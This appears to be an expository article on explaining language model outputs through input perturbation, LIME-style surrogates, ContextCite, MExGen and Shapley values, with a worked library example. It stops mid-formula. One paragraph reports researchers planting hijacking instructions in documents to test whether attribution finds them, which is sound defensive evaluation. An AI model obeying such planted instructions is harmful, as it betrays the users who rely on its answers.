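# Feature perturbation, Shapley attribution and attention visualisation as explanations of language model outputs

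## What is being explained, and what would count as explaining it?

Feature perturbation, Shapley attribution and attention visualisation are three families of methods for explaining what a language model has written. Perturbation methods change parts of the input and measure how the output changes. Shapley methods divide credit for the output among the parts of the input, using a rule from cooperative game theory. Attention visualisation displays weights that the model computes as it combines information from different positions in the text. These methods usually produce a piece of text with each part scored or shaded. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) lists ways researchers have used such scores, including attaching citations to generated statements and looking for bias.

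### Tokens and generation

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a single character, a piece of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. In English it averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, because "Krusty" and "Krab" are each split in two. The model then assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5) a probability of coming next. In the example, "No" is the most probable next token, at about 36%.

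A program turns these probabilities into text in a loop. Raschka, in *autoregressive text generation*, illustrates one step with the prompt "Every effort moves you". The model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, the program converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If the rule picks a comma, the program appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model emits an end-of-text token or the answer reaches the application's length limit. Sampling can give different answers to the same prompt, so attribution methods generally explain the probability of the answer that appeared, without explaining the random draw.

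Each new token depends on the prompt and on every token before it. The probability of a whole answer R, consisting of the tokens r₁ to rₙ, is therefore a product:

p(R | prompt) = p(r₁ | prompt) × p(r₂ | prompt, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Such products shrink quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a six-token answer has a probability of 0.53, and a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Researchers mostly work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum.

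Autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time, remain the dominant kind of language model (*Diffusion Language Models*, 2026; Dieleman, *Continuous diffusion language models*, 2026). The model in Google's *DiffusionGemma* is an exception. It starts from a block of 256 random placeholder tokens and refines them all in parallel, so within a block there is no left-to-right order of choices for the product to follow.

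The output to be explained can be a single token, a sentence or the whole response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, is given a report of an American football game and asked the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answers 21 yards, then lists all three of the kicks in the report. An investigator may want to know what led to the token "21", given that the report also mentions kicks of 27 and 25 yards. The explanation for that token can differ from the explanation for the full sentence, since the model could take the player's name from the question, but not the number. Explaining every output token separately also produces a score for each pair of input and output tokens, so eight input tokens and six output tokens give 48 scores.

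Sometimes the output is a decision, such as "yes" over "no", and the quantity to explain is the gap between the scores of the two options. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a model's choice to add a citation this way, by comparing its score for an opening bracket with its score for a full stop. Reasoning models generate intermediate tokens before the visible answer, so anyone explaining the answer must also decide how to treat those tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat them as input and ask which intermediate thoughts influenced the final response.

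### Units, target scores and baselines

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that someone produces after the fact, for a model not built to explain itself. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) contrasts it with a built-in explanation, which a model produces along with its prediction. Many post-hoc explanations are attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) explains that the most common version for text assigns one score to each token. These attributions are local, meaning that they concern one output for one prompt, and a word that mattered there may not matter in the next prompt.

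The unit is the piece of input that receives one score, and it need not be a token. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which attributes an answer to the documents in a prompt, mostly scores sentences, but its definition also allows words, paragraphs and whole documents. The choice of unit limits what the explanation can show. If the unit is a document, the scores can't show which of its sentences made the difference.

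The target score is the number that the attribution explains. For generated text, it is often the log-probability of the original answer. Some closed models do not return log-probabilities, so an investigator may have to compare the text of the new answer with that of the old one, or record only whether the answer changed. Mindful Modeler warns that when the target is a fixed answer, the attribution reflects only changes in the most likely token, which makes the explanation much rougher.

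The baseline is what replaces a unit when a method treats that unit as absent. The method may delete the words, put a mask token in their place or substitute other text. This choice changes what the score means. Deleting a town's name from a prompt measures the effect of that name compared with no name, and may leave a broken sentence. Replacing it with another town's name keeps the sentence natural, but measures the effect of the original name compared with the replacement.

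*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing explanation methods in terms of three choices: how each method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises each feature's influence from those measurements. Two methods can therefore disagree about the same answer without either being wrong, because they removed words differently or measured different things. Raw attention weights fall outside this scheme because they are obtained without removing anything.

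### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated faithfulness with plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes or would do under a stated change. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces nobody. If the investigator instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answers as the model's reasons, the explanation would be entirely plausible but unrelated to the model.

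Explanations that are persuasive but unfaithful are dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Suppose a heat map over a film review gives its highest scores to "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The map may be unfaithful, or the model may really rely on the articles because of some accident in its training data. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. They also distrust evidence that an explanation helps people with their work. They imagine a system that highlights random content words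 when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the better-looking maps, even though none of the maps would show how the model reached its answer.

Faithfulness is also separate from the accuracy of the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can correctly reflect how a model arrived at a wrong answer. Someone investigating the cause of an error needs that kind of explanation.

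Jacovi and Goldberg expected no method to be faithful in every case, and asked for measures of how faithful a method is. Researchers have not agreed on such a measure. Sun still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and researchers have to rely on proxies that may capture different things.

The basic proxy is the deletion test. An investigator ranks the units by their attribution scores, deletes the k highest, and computes the target score of the original answer again from what is left of the prompt. With log-probability as the target score, the result is what Cohen-Wang and colleagues call the top-k log-probability drop:

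drop = log p(R | full prompt) − log p(R | prompt without the k highest-scored units)

If the deletion cuts the probability of the answer from 0.6 to 0.15, the drop in log-probability is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. If two methods each select five sentences, the one whose selection causes the larger drop when deleted has done better at finding sentences the answer depended on. Two related measures are comprehensiveness, which is the loss of confidence when the investigator removes the highlighted text, and sufficiency, which is how well the prediction holds when only that text remains. Deletion tests also have weaknesses, partly because a prompt with missing text may be unlike anything the model normally processes.

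### One answer from retrieved documents, and four questions about it

Many of the outputs that people want explained come from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers with retrieved documents in its prompt. In the simplest form, a user asks a question, and a retriever searches a collection and returns the documents it ranks as most relevant. The system puts these documents in a prompt with the question and some instructions, and the language model, here called the generator, writes the answer from that prompt one token at a time. Van Dort and Heuss used about the smallest possible case, without a live retriever. Their prompt contained instructions on when to cite, a single document stating that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and a question asking for the capital of Uganda. Commercial search systems add many more steps between question and prompt.

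A user who asks such a system "why did you say that?" may have any of four questions in mind.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define contributive attribution as identifying which inputs influenced an output. They distinguish it from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support a statement. The two differ when a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. Corroborative attribution may find nothing, because no passage supports the false statement, but contributive attribution should identify the sentence that the model misread.

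Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, treat the question of how a model computed its output as a separate line of research, mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. Knowing which inputs were influential does not answer this question. Lyu and colleagues mention sorting algorithms, two of which can work in entirely different ways even though both return the same sorted list for any given input. Someone who only changed the inputs and watched the outputs could not tell them apart.

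Whether an output is correct is a separate question from what influenced it. A mistaken document can influence an answer, and a correct, well-supported answer does not prove that the supporting document influenced it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* with the capital of Germany. A model may take "Berlin" from a retrieved document and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The text is identical in both cases. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were of the second kind. More recently, van Dort and Heuss looked inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and found that whether it cites a document relies heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the document and the question.

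The retriever selected those inputs before the generator produced its first token. An investigator can delete a document from the prompt to learn how much the answer depended on it, but this experiment gives no information about why the retriever returned that document, or about the documents it did not return.

### Three passages and one answer

An invented example lets us compare methods on equal terms. A user asks in what year a town's library opened, and the prompt contains three passages. Passage A, from a local newspaper, states the year. Passage B, from a history of the town, states the same year. Passage C is about bus routes and is irrelevant. The unit is the passage, the baseline is deletion, and the target score is the probability that the model gives the correct year. This is 0.9 if the prompt contains A, B or both, and 0.1 otherwise, because the model occasionally gets the year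 right without help.

Three passages make eight possible subsets:

| Passages left in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| A | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.9 |
| A and C | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 |

The table shows what the model would do under every possible deletion of whole passages. Real prompts never come with such a table. One example in *ContextCite* has a context of 98 sentences, which has about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, and an investigator can run the model on only a tiny sample of them. Here all eight results are known, so if two methods that work by deleting passages give A, B and C different scores, they differ only in how they reduce those eight numbers to three.

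## What does changing or removing parts of the prompt reveal?

In a perturbation experiment, the investigator chooses units of the prompt and a baseline, then reruns the model with some units missing and compares the new target score with the original. If the score falls sharply when one sentence is missing, the output depended on that sentence, at least with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

When the target is log-probability, the model receives the altered prompt followed by the original answer in the rerun, rather than writing a new answer. The investigator records the probability the model gives to each token of that answer. Both runs therefore score each token after the same preceding response tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026), which describes an attribution method for reasoning models, defines its target score as the summed log-probability of a stored response.

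### Removing one unit at a time

Leave-one-out, the simplest design, removes a unit, records the change, restores the unit and moves on to the next. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, write the score of the i-th word as

score(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

where x is the input, y is the model's original prediction and f is the probability the model gives to that prediction. A positive score means that the prediction became less probable without the word. An input of n units needs n extra runs.

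In the library example, all three passages score zero. Passages A and B both state the year, so the probability stays at 0.9 when either one is removed, and removing C also changes nothing. Each score correctly describes the effect of one deletion, but A and B still matter, because removing both lowers the probability to 0.1. From the three scores alone, a reader cannot tell duplicated evidence from an irrelevant bus timetable. The scores would also be zero if the model had known the year from training and ignored the passages.

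Leave-one-out can also overstate the combined effect of passages. Suppose passage A names the library's architect, passage B gives the year that architect's only building in the town opened, and the model needs both to answer. Removing either passage lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so each scores 0.8. The scores add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 drop from removing both.

### LIME: a simple model fitted to many altered inputs

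To detect duplicated evidence, an investigator has to remove units together. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a method for this called LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME was designed for classifiers, which assign an input to one of a few categories.

LIME represents each altered text as a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every word that is present. To make an altered text, it draws at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It runs the classifier on each altered text, gives more weight to those that are close to the original, and fits a linear model g that predicts the classifier's output from the ones and zeros. The fit minimises

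Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered text, z′ is its row of ones and zeros, f(z) is the probability from the classifier and g(z′) is the linear model's prediction. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the altered text and the original x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The last term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. For text it is a cap on the number of words that may have a non-zero coefficient. LIME selects those words with LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimates their coefficients by least squares. The coefficients are the attribution scores.

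Changing or removing words in the input can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant ones, a problem its accuracy may not show. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate this with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism and was right on 94% of posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

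In the library example no sampling is necessary, because all eight results are known. A linear model fitted to them with equal weights is

predicted probability = 0.3 + 0.4 × A + 0.4 × B + 0 × C

where each letter is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient for A is the average probability over the four subsets that contain A, which is 0.9, minus the average over the four that do not, which is 0.5.

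| Passages present (C makes no difference) | Actual probability | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 1.1 |

These scores separate the useful passages from the useless one, which leave-one-out failed to do. But 0.4 is the average of two different effects. Removing A lowers the probability by 0.8 if B is already gone and by nothing if B is there. The fitted model explains two thirds of the variance in the eight results (R² = 0.67), and one of its predictions is a probability greater than 1.

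The scores also don't show how the passages work together. If the model needs both A and B, as in the architect example, the same fit again gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0, with an R² of 0.67. Only the constant changes, from 0.3 to −0.1. You therefore can't tell from the coefficients whether either passage alone is enough or both are necessary, although leave-one-out separates these cases easily.

LIME's scores also depend on how it weights the samples. As σ shrinks, prompts missing only one passage have more influence on the fit, and the scores for A and B fall from 0.4 towards the zeros that leave-one-out gives. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation when a model is highly non-linear even close to the original input. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing this to the user. Because LIME samples at random, a second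 run can also give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

### ContextCite: which sentences led to this statement?

LIME is harder to apply to a language model because the output is text and each run takes a lot of computation, while LIME uses thousands of runs by default. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts LIME to answers generated from a context. It removes each sentence of the context with probability one half, computes the probability p that the model would generate the original answer from the remaining sentences, and repeats this a few dozen times. It then uses LASSO to fit a linear model to the log-odds of the answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), which, unlike p, is not confined to values between 0 and 1. Every altered prompt has the same weight, so the scores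 describe the model's behaviour under deletions of any size, including those that leave little of the original context.

In the library example, a probability of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2, and 0.1 to −2.2. Without the LASSO penalty, the fit gives 2.2 to A, 2.2 to B and 0 to C. Its predictions, converted back to probabilities, are 0.96 with both passages, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, so the impossible probability is gone. R² is still 0.67, however, because the change of scale does not remove the interaction between A and B.

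For the 98-sentence context mentioned earlier, ContextCite needed 32 runs, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. This is enough because a generated statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, and the number of runs a LASSO fit requires grows mainly with the number of sentences that matter and only logarithmically with the total. The runs can happen in parallel, but together they still use about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer.

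Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and summaries of news stories. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the responses, and the researchers attributed each response sentence separately. They measured how much its log-probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scored sentences from the prompt. They also computed the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well the attribution predicts the effect of random deletions. To compute it, they deleted many random sets of prompt sentences, added up the scores of the sentences that remained each time, and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the response sentence.

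With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and semantic similarity on these tests, and more runs could improve it further. No method can beat leave-one-out at finding the single most damaging deletion, because it tests every one. But leave-one-out can do worse than other methods on groups of sentences, and it is slow on long texts such as the Wikipedia articles in the test, which averaged 166 sentences.

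The researchers also tested ContextCite on cases where they knew the right answer. They planted instructions in a document to hijack the model's response, and checked whether ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score. It did for 90% of a small set of handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini and 85% of computer-optimised ones. On Llama-3-8B it succeeded in 90 of 91 cases. This is good evidence that the method finds a single dominant cause when there is one.

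Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected their linear model to fail when many sentences repeat the same information. In the library example, if five passages state the year instead of two, the coefficient of each (on the probability scale) falls from 0.4 to 0.05. On average, only one altered prompt in 32 omits all five, so a run of ContextCite might never include a prompt in which the answer disappears. The researchers recommend holding out a few altered prompts to check the fit before trusting the scores.

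### MExGen: from paragraphs down to words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a framework that can identify which phrases or words in a long document affect a model's output. It also works with systems that return only text. MExGen first scores large units such as paragraphs or sentences, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. In the paper's example, a model uses a two-sentence biography to answer where Beyoncé was born. Without the second sentence, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, so MExGen divides that sentence into smaller pieces, such as "Born" and "in Houston", and leaves the first sentence whole.

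MExGen's scoring methods include C-LIME, a version of LIME that takes less compute. It uses about five or ten runs per unit and removes at most a few units at once (two or three in the experiments). This keeps the altered prompts close to the original but limits what the method can find. If four passages state the year and no run removes more than three, the answer never changes, and all four passages score zero.

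For systems that do not return probabilities, MExGen has the model write a new answer from each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original answer. One measure compares the answers' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another, BERTScore, matches the two answers token by token. BARTScore uses the probability that a separate language model would produce the original answer if given the new one. A fourth measure scores whether the original answer logically implies the new one.

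Monteiro Paes and colleagues evaluated the methods on news summaries and questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, with 500 or 1,000 examples for each combination of model and dataset. They deleted units in order of attribution score until a fifth of the text was gone, plotted the fall in the target score, and reported the area under the curve. A larger area means the method ranked the most important units near the top. C-LIME beat PartitionSHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, in seven of eight combinations. The widest gap was 56.4 to 38.5, for Llama-3-8B answering questions. PartitionSHAP led only for Flan-UL2 summarising news, by 33.2 to 32.1. Leave-one-out was never more than 2.5 points behind C-LIME, so duplicated evidence may have been uncommon in these texts, or the test may not have been sensitive to it.

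The researchers also compared MExGen with models' explanations of their own outputs. They showed a model the article, divided into numbered units, and the summary it had written, and told it to rank the units that had been most important for producing the summary.

| Articles | Model | Target score | C-LIME | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
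| XSUM | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 |

C-LIME did best in every comparison, but the test favoured it. The test deletes units and measures the target score, which is also how C-LIME ranks them, whereas the models had to rank the units without trying any deletions. The table therefore shows that the models were worse than C-LIME at predicting the effects of deletion. DeepSeek-V3, the much larger of the two models, came close to C-LIME on one dataset. Both models are now well behind the best available, and the gap could be different for current models.

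### The unit, the baseline and the target score

In the library example, leave-one-out gives zero to A and zero to B. If the investigator treats A and B as one unit, "passages about the library", the same method gives that unit 0.8, even though the model and the prompt haven't changed. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used words as units instead of sentences, ContextCite predicted the effects of random deletions less well. They suggest that a statement may depend on many separate words, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

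Deletion is only one baseline. *DeltaTrace* uses the embedding of the end-of-text token as the reference point for each token. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text and all positions unchanged but blocks every other position from attending to the chosen token. ReAgent, one of the methods tested in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), substitutes plausible alternative words. That paper cautions that results depend on whether words are masked or replaced, and recommends that researchers compare methods under identical perturbations.

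The method of removing text can greatly change how faithful an explanation appears. *ICE* (2026) compares deleting text with filling the gap from retrieved text, and scores the faithfulness of explanations by a win rate. For attention-based explanations of Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infilling. On long film reviews, infilling gave the same model the higher win rate, 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. Deleting most of a long review probably damages the text so much that the test is a poor measure of the explanation's faithfulness.

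Other changes of baseline matter less. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeats its whole benchmark with padding tokens instead of zeroed embeddings as the baseline, and on LLaMA and Qwen models its methods keep their ranking relative to rival methods. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with words suggested by another language model and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. An investigator cannot know in advance whether the choice of baseline will matter, so it is worth repeating an attribution with a second baseline before relying on it.

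The choice of target score also changes how units are ranked. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues explained the same summaries with different targets, embedding similarity and BERTScore ranked the units in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.91). The correlation between log-probability and the text-based targets was only 0.43 to 0.58. Log-probability gave good results whichever target the researchers used for evaluation, and they recommend it where it is available. But in a study of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57% thought the BERTScore highlights explained the summary better, against 35% for log-probability. Those answers measure plausibility, so they don't justify preferring BERTScore for understanding the model.

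The result also depends on which part of the response is being explained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a context that includes a person's year of birth and a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." An attribution for the second sentence may show no source in the context, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence, which stays in place when the context changes.

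### When the altered prompt is itself strange

When deleting part of a prompt changes the output, the cause could be the missing information or the damaged text. Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. In another example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the context reads "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the sentence about Charlie, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

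Feng and colleagues showed in 2018 how badly models could behave on inputs with words removed. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One question, asked about a paragraph that contained the answer, was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The procedure reduced it to "did", yet the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score on the reading-comprehension task fell from 80.6 with the original questions to 31.7 with the reduced ones. The leave-one-out importance scores were also unstable. In one question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

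Those were small, specialised models, but related problems persist. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that language models may still predict the sentiment of a text after every word that expresses sentiment is removed. Unnatural text can trigger a refusal, and removing even a comma can change an output. A drop in the target score may therefore have little to do with the content of the deleted unit.

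*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argued that altered inputs should resemble the training data. Researchers disagree about how to produce such inputs. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a mask token, arguing that this removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accepts that reasoning only for a model trained constantly on masked text. Ordinary autoregressive models never learned to treat zero embeddings, padding or a mask token absent from their training as missing information.

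*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) keeps every token and adds random noise to its embedding. It first finds how much noise each token can take before the model's top prediction changes. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records how much the probability of the prediction falls. The evaluation covered six models with up to 9 billion parameters and measured faithfulness as the logarithm of a method's score relative to random attribution. On short factual completions, Noiser averaged 1.81, against 0.46 for occlusion (blanking out parts of the input one after another) and 0.44 for LIME. On biographies, the averages were 5.58, 3.67 and 1.54 respectively. Some of Noiser's lead may come from the test itself, which corrupts embeddings in proportion to the attribution scores and so is closer to Noiser's own procedure than to deletion.

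Another approach is to rewrite the prompt so that it still reads naturally. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to make changes that are more realistic than deleting words or inserting random ones. As with the substituted town name earlier, this compares the original text with its replacement rather than with missing information. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that synthetic text can contain hidden patterns that the model responds to.

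In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a separate model to identify influential sentences, so that they can explain a new answer without running the original system again. They face the same difficulty during training, because they hide parts of the prompt. They reduce it by periodically sending shortened prompts to the original system and training the separate model on the real responses.

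### What a perturbation result establishes

The strongest defence of perturbation is that each result shows the causal effect of the exact change made. The investigator changes one part of the prompt, holds the rest and the model fixed, and recomputes the score of the same answer, so any difference in the score is due to that change. Even if the altered prompt is ungrammatical, the result still shows how the model responds to that prompt.

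Feng and colleagues defend leave-one-out with an example. The question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gave practice sites for both teams. With "Broncos" removed, nobody could tell which team the question was about, yet the model's confidence hardly changed. Leave-one-out would give the word a low score, which reveals a fault in the model rather than a mistake in the method, because the model really was ignoring the word. Feng and colleagues add that leave-one-out misses similar faults that appear only after several words are removed.

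This defence covers the measurement, but a broader conclusion needs more evidence. Suppose deleting a town's name cuts the log-probability of an answer by 1.4. Before concluding that the model was using the name to identify the town, an investigator would also want to substitute another town's name and to delete an irrelevant word from the same sentence. If deleting the irrelevant word has a similar effect, the broken sentence is the more likely cause of the drop. Deleting a document from the prompt also doesn't show what would happen if it were missing from the collection the system searches, since the retriever might then return a different document instead.

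The defence is weaker for systems that return only text, because two answers may differ partly by chance. The investigator can estimate this chance variation by running the original prompt several times and comparing the answers. If deleting text changes the answer no more than rerunning the original prompt does, the change is not evidence that the deleted text mattered.

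## What does a Shapley value measure?

In the library example, leave-one-out gives passages A and B zero because it never measures what either adds when the other is missing. Game theorists face a similar problem when several people earn money together and the amount each one adds depends on who else takes part. In the early 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such earnings.

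### Dividing a joint gain

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a value function v, which gives the payoff v(S) that any group of players S could earn on its own. Groups are also called coalitions. Suppose the players join one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount by which the payoff rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The formula is

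φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the Shapley value of player i, the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is player i's marginal contribution, the change in payoff when i joins S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S come before i in a random order. There are n! orders in total. The players in S can come first in |S|! different orders, and the players after i can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. With three players, the weight is 1/3 when i joins first, 1/6 for each of the two players who could be there alone before i, and 1/3 when i joins last.

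In the library example the players are the passages, and the payoff is the probability that the model gives the correct year. It is 0.1 with no passages and 0.9 with A, B or both. Three passages have six possible orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
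| C, B, A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Whichever of A and B comes first gets the whole 0.8, and each comes first in half the orders. The three averages add up to 0.8, the full gain from 0.1 to 0.9.

### Four axioms and one solution

Shapley's method is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total gain, v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the payoff with no players.
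- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games with the same players are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of their scores in the two.

The proof of uniqueness is short, and it helps to explain what the scores leave out. Any game can be broken down into bonuses, positive or negative, each of which is paid only when every member of a particular group is present. For a single bonus, the null-player axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency require its members to share the bonus equally. Additivity then requires each player's total to be the sum of these shares. In the library example, the payoff is

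v = 0.1 + 0.8 × A + 0.8 × B − 0.8 × A × B

where each letter is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is absent. A and B each earn 0.8 alone, and they share equally the −0.8 that corrects for counting the same evidence twice. Each therefore gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

Additivity is the most controversial of the four. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning, and that dropping this axiom allows other methods. One splits the gain equally among all players except null players. If one player always adds 3 and another always adds 1, this method gives each of them 2, while their Shapley values are 3 and 1.

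For generated text, there is a good reply to this objection when the target score is log-probability. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so adding games together has a natural meaning. Additivity then ensures that a passage's Shapley value for the whole answer equals the sum of its Shapley values for the individual tokens. This reply does not work when the target is the probability itself, because token probabilities multiply.

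### From players to inputs

According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for computing Shapley values, Štrumbelj and Kononenko were the first to use them to explain model predictions, in 2010. Lundberg and Lee popularised the approach as SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The players are the features of one input, and the payoff v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known.

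Lundberg and Lee observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction with a sum:

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They asked for three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's actual output when all the features are present. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee stated that only Shapley values have all three properties, so LIME, with its own choice of weights, must sometimes violate local accuracy or consistency.

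The theorem was missing one requirement, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had argued did not need to be stated separately. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample in which a model multiplies three features that all equal 1. A method that always adds the features in the same order has all three properties, but it gives practically all the credit to the last feature.

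Lundberg and Lee also showed that a suitably weighted linear regression gives exactly the Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, finds the φ's that minimise

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ)²

where the outer sum runs over groups of features S and the inner sum over the features in S. The weight of each group is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

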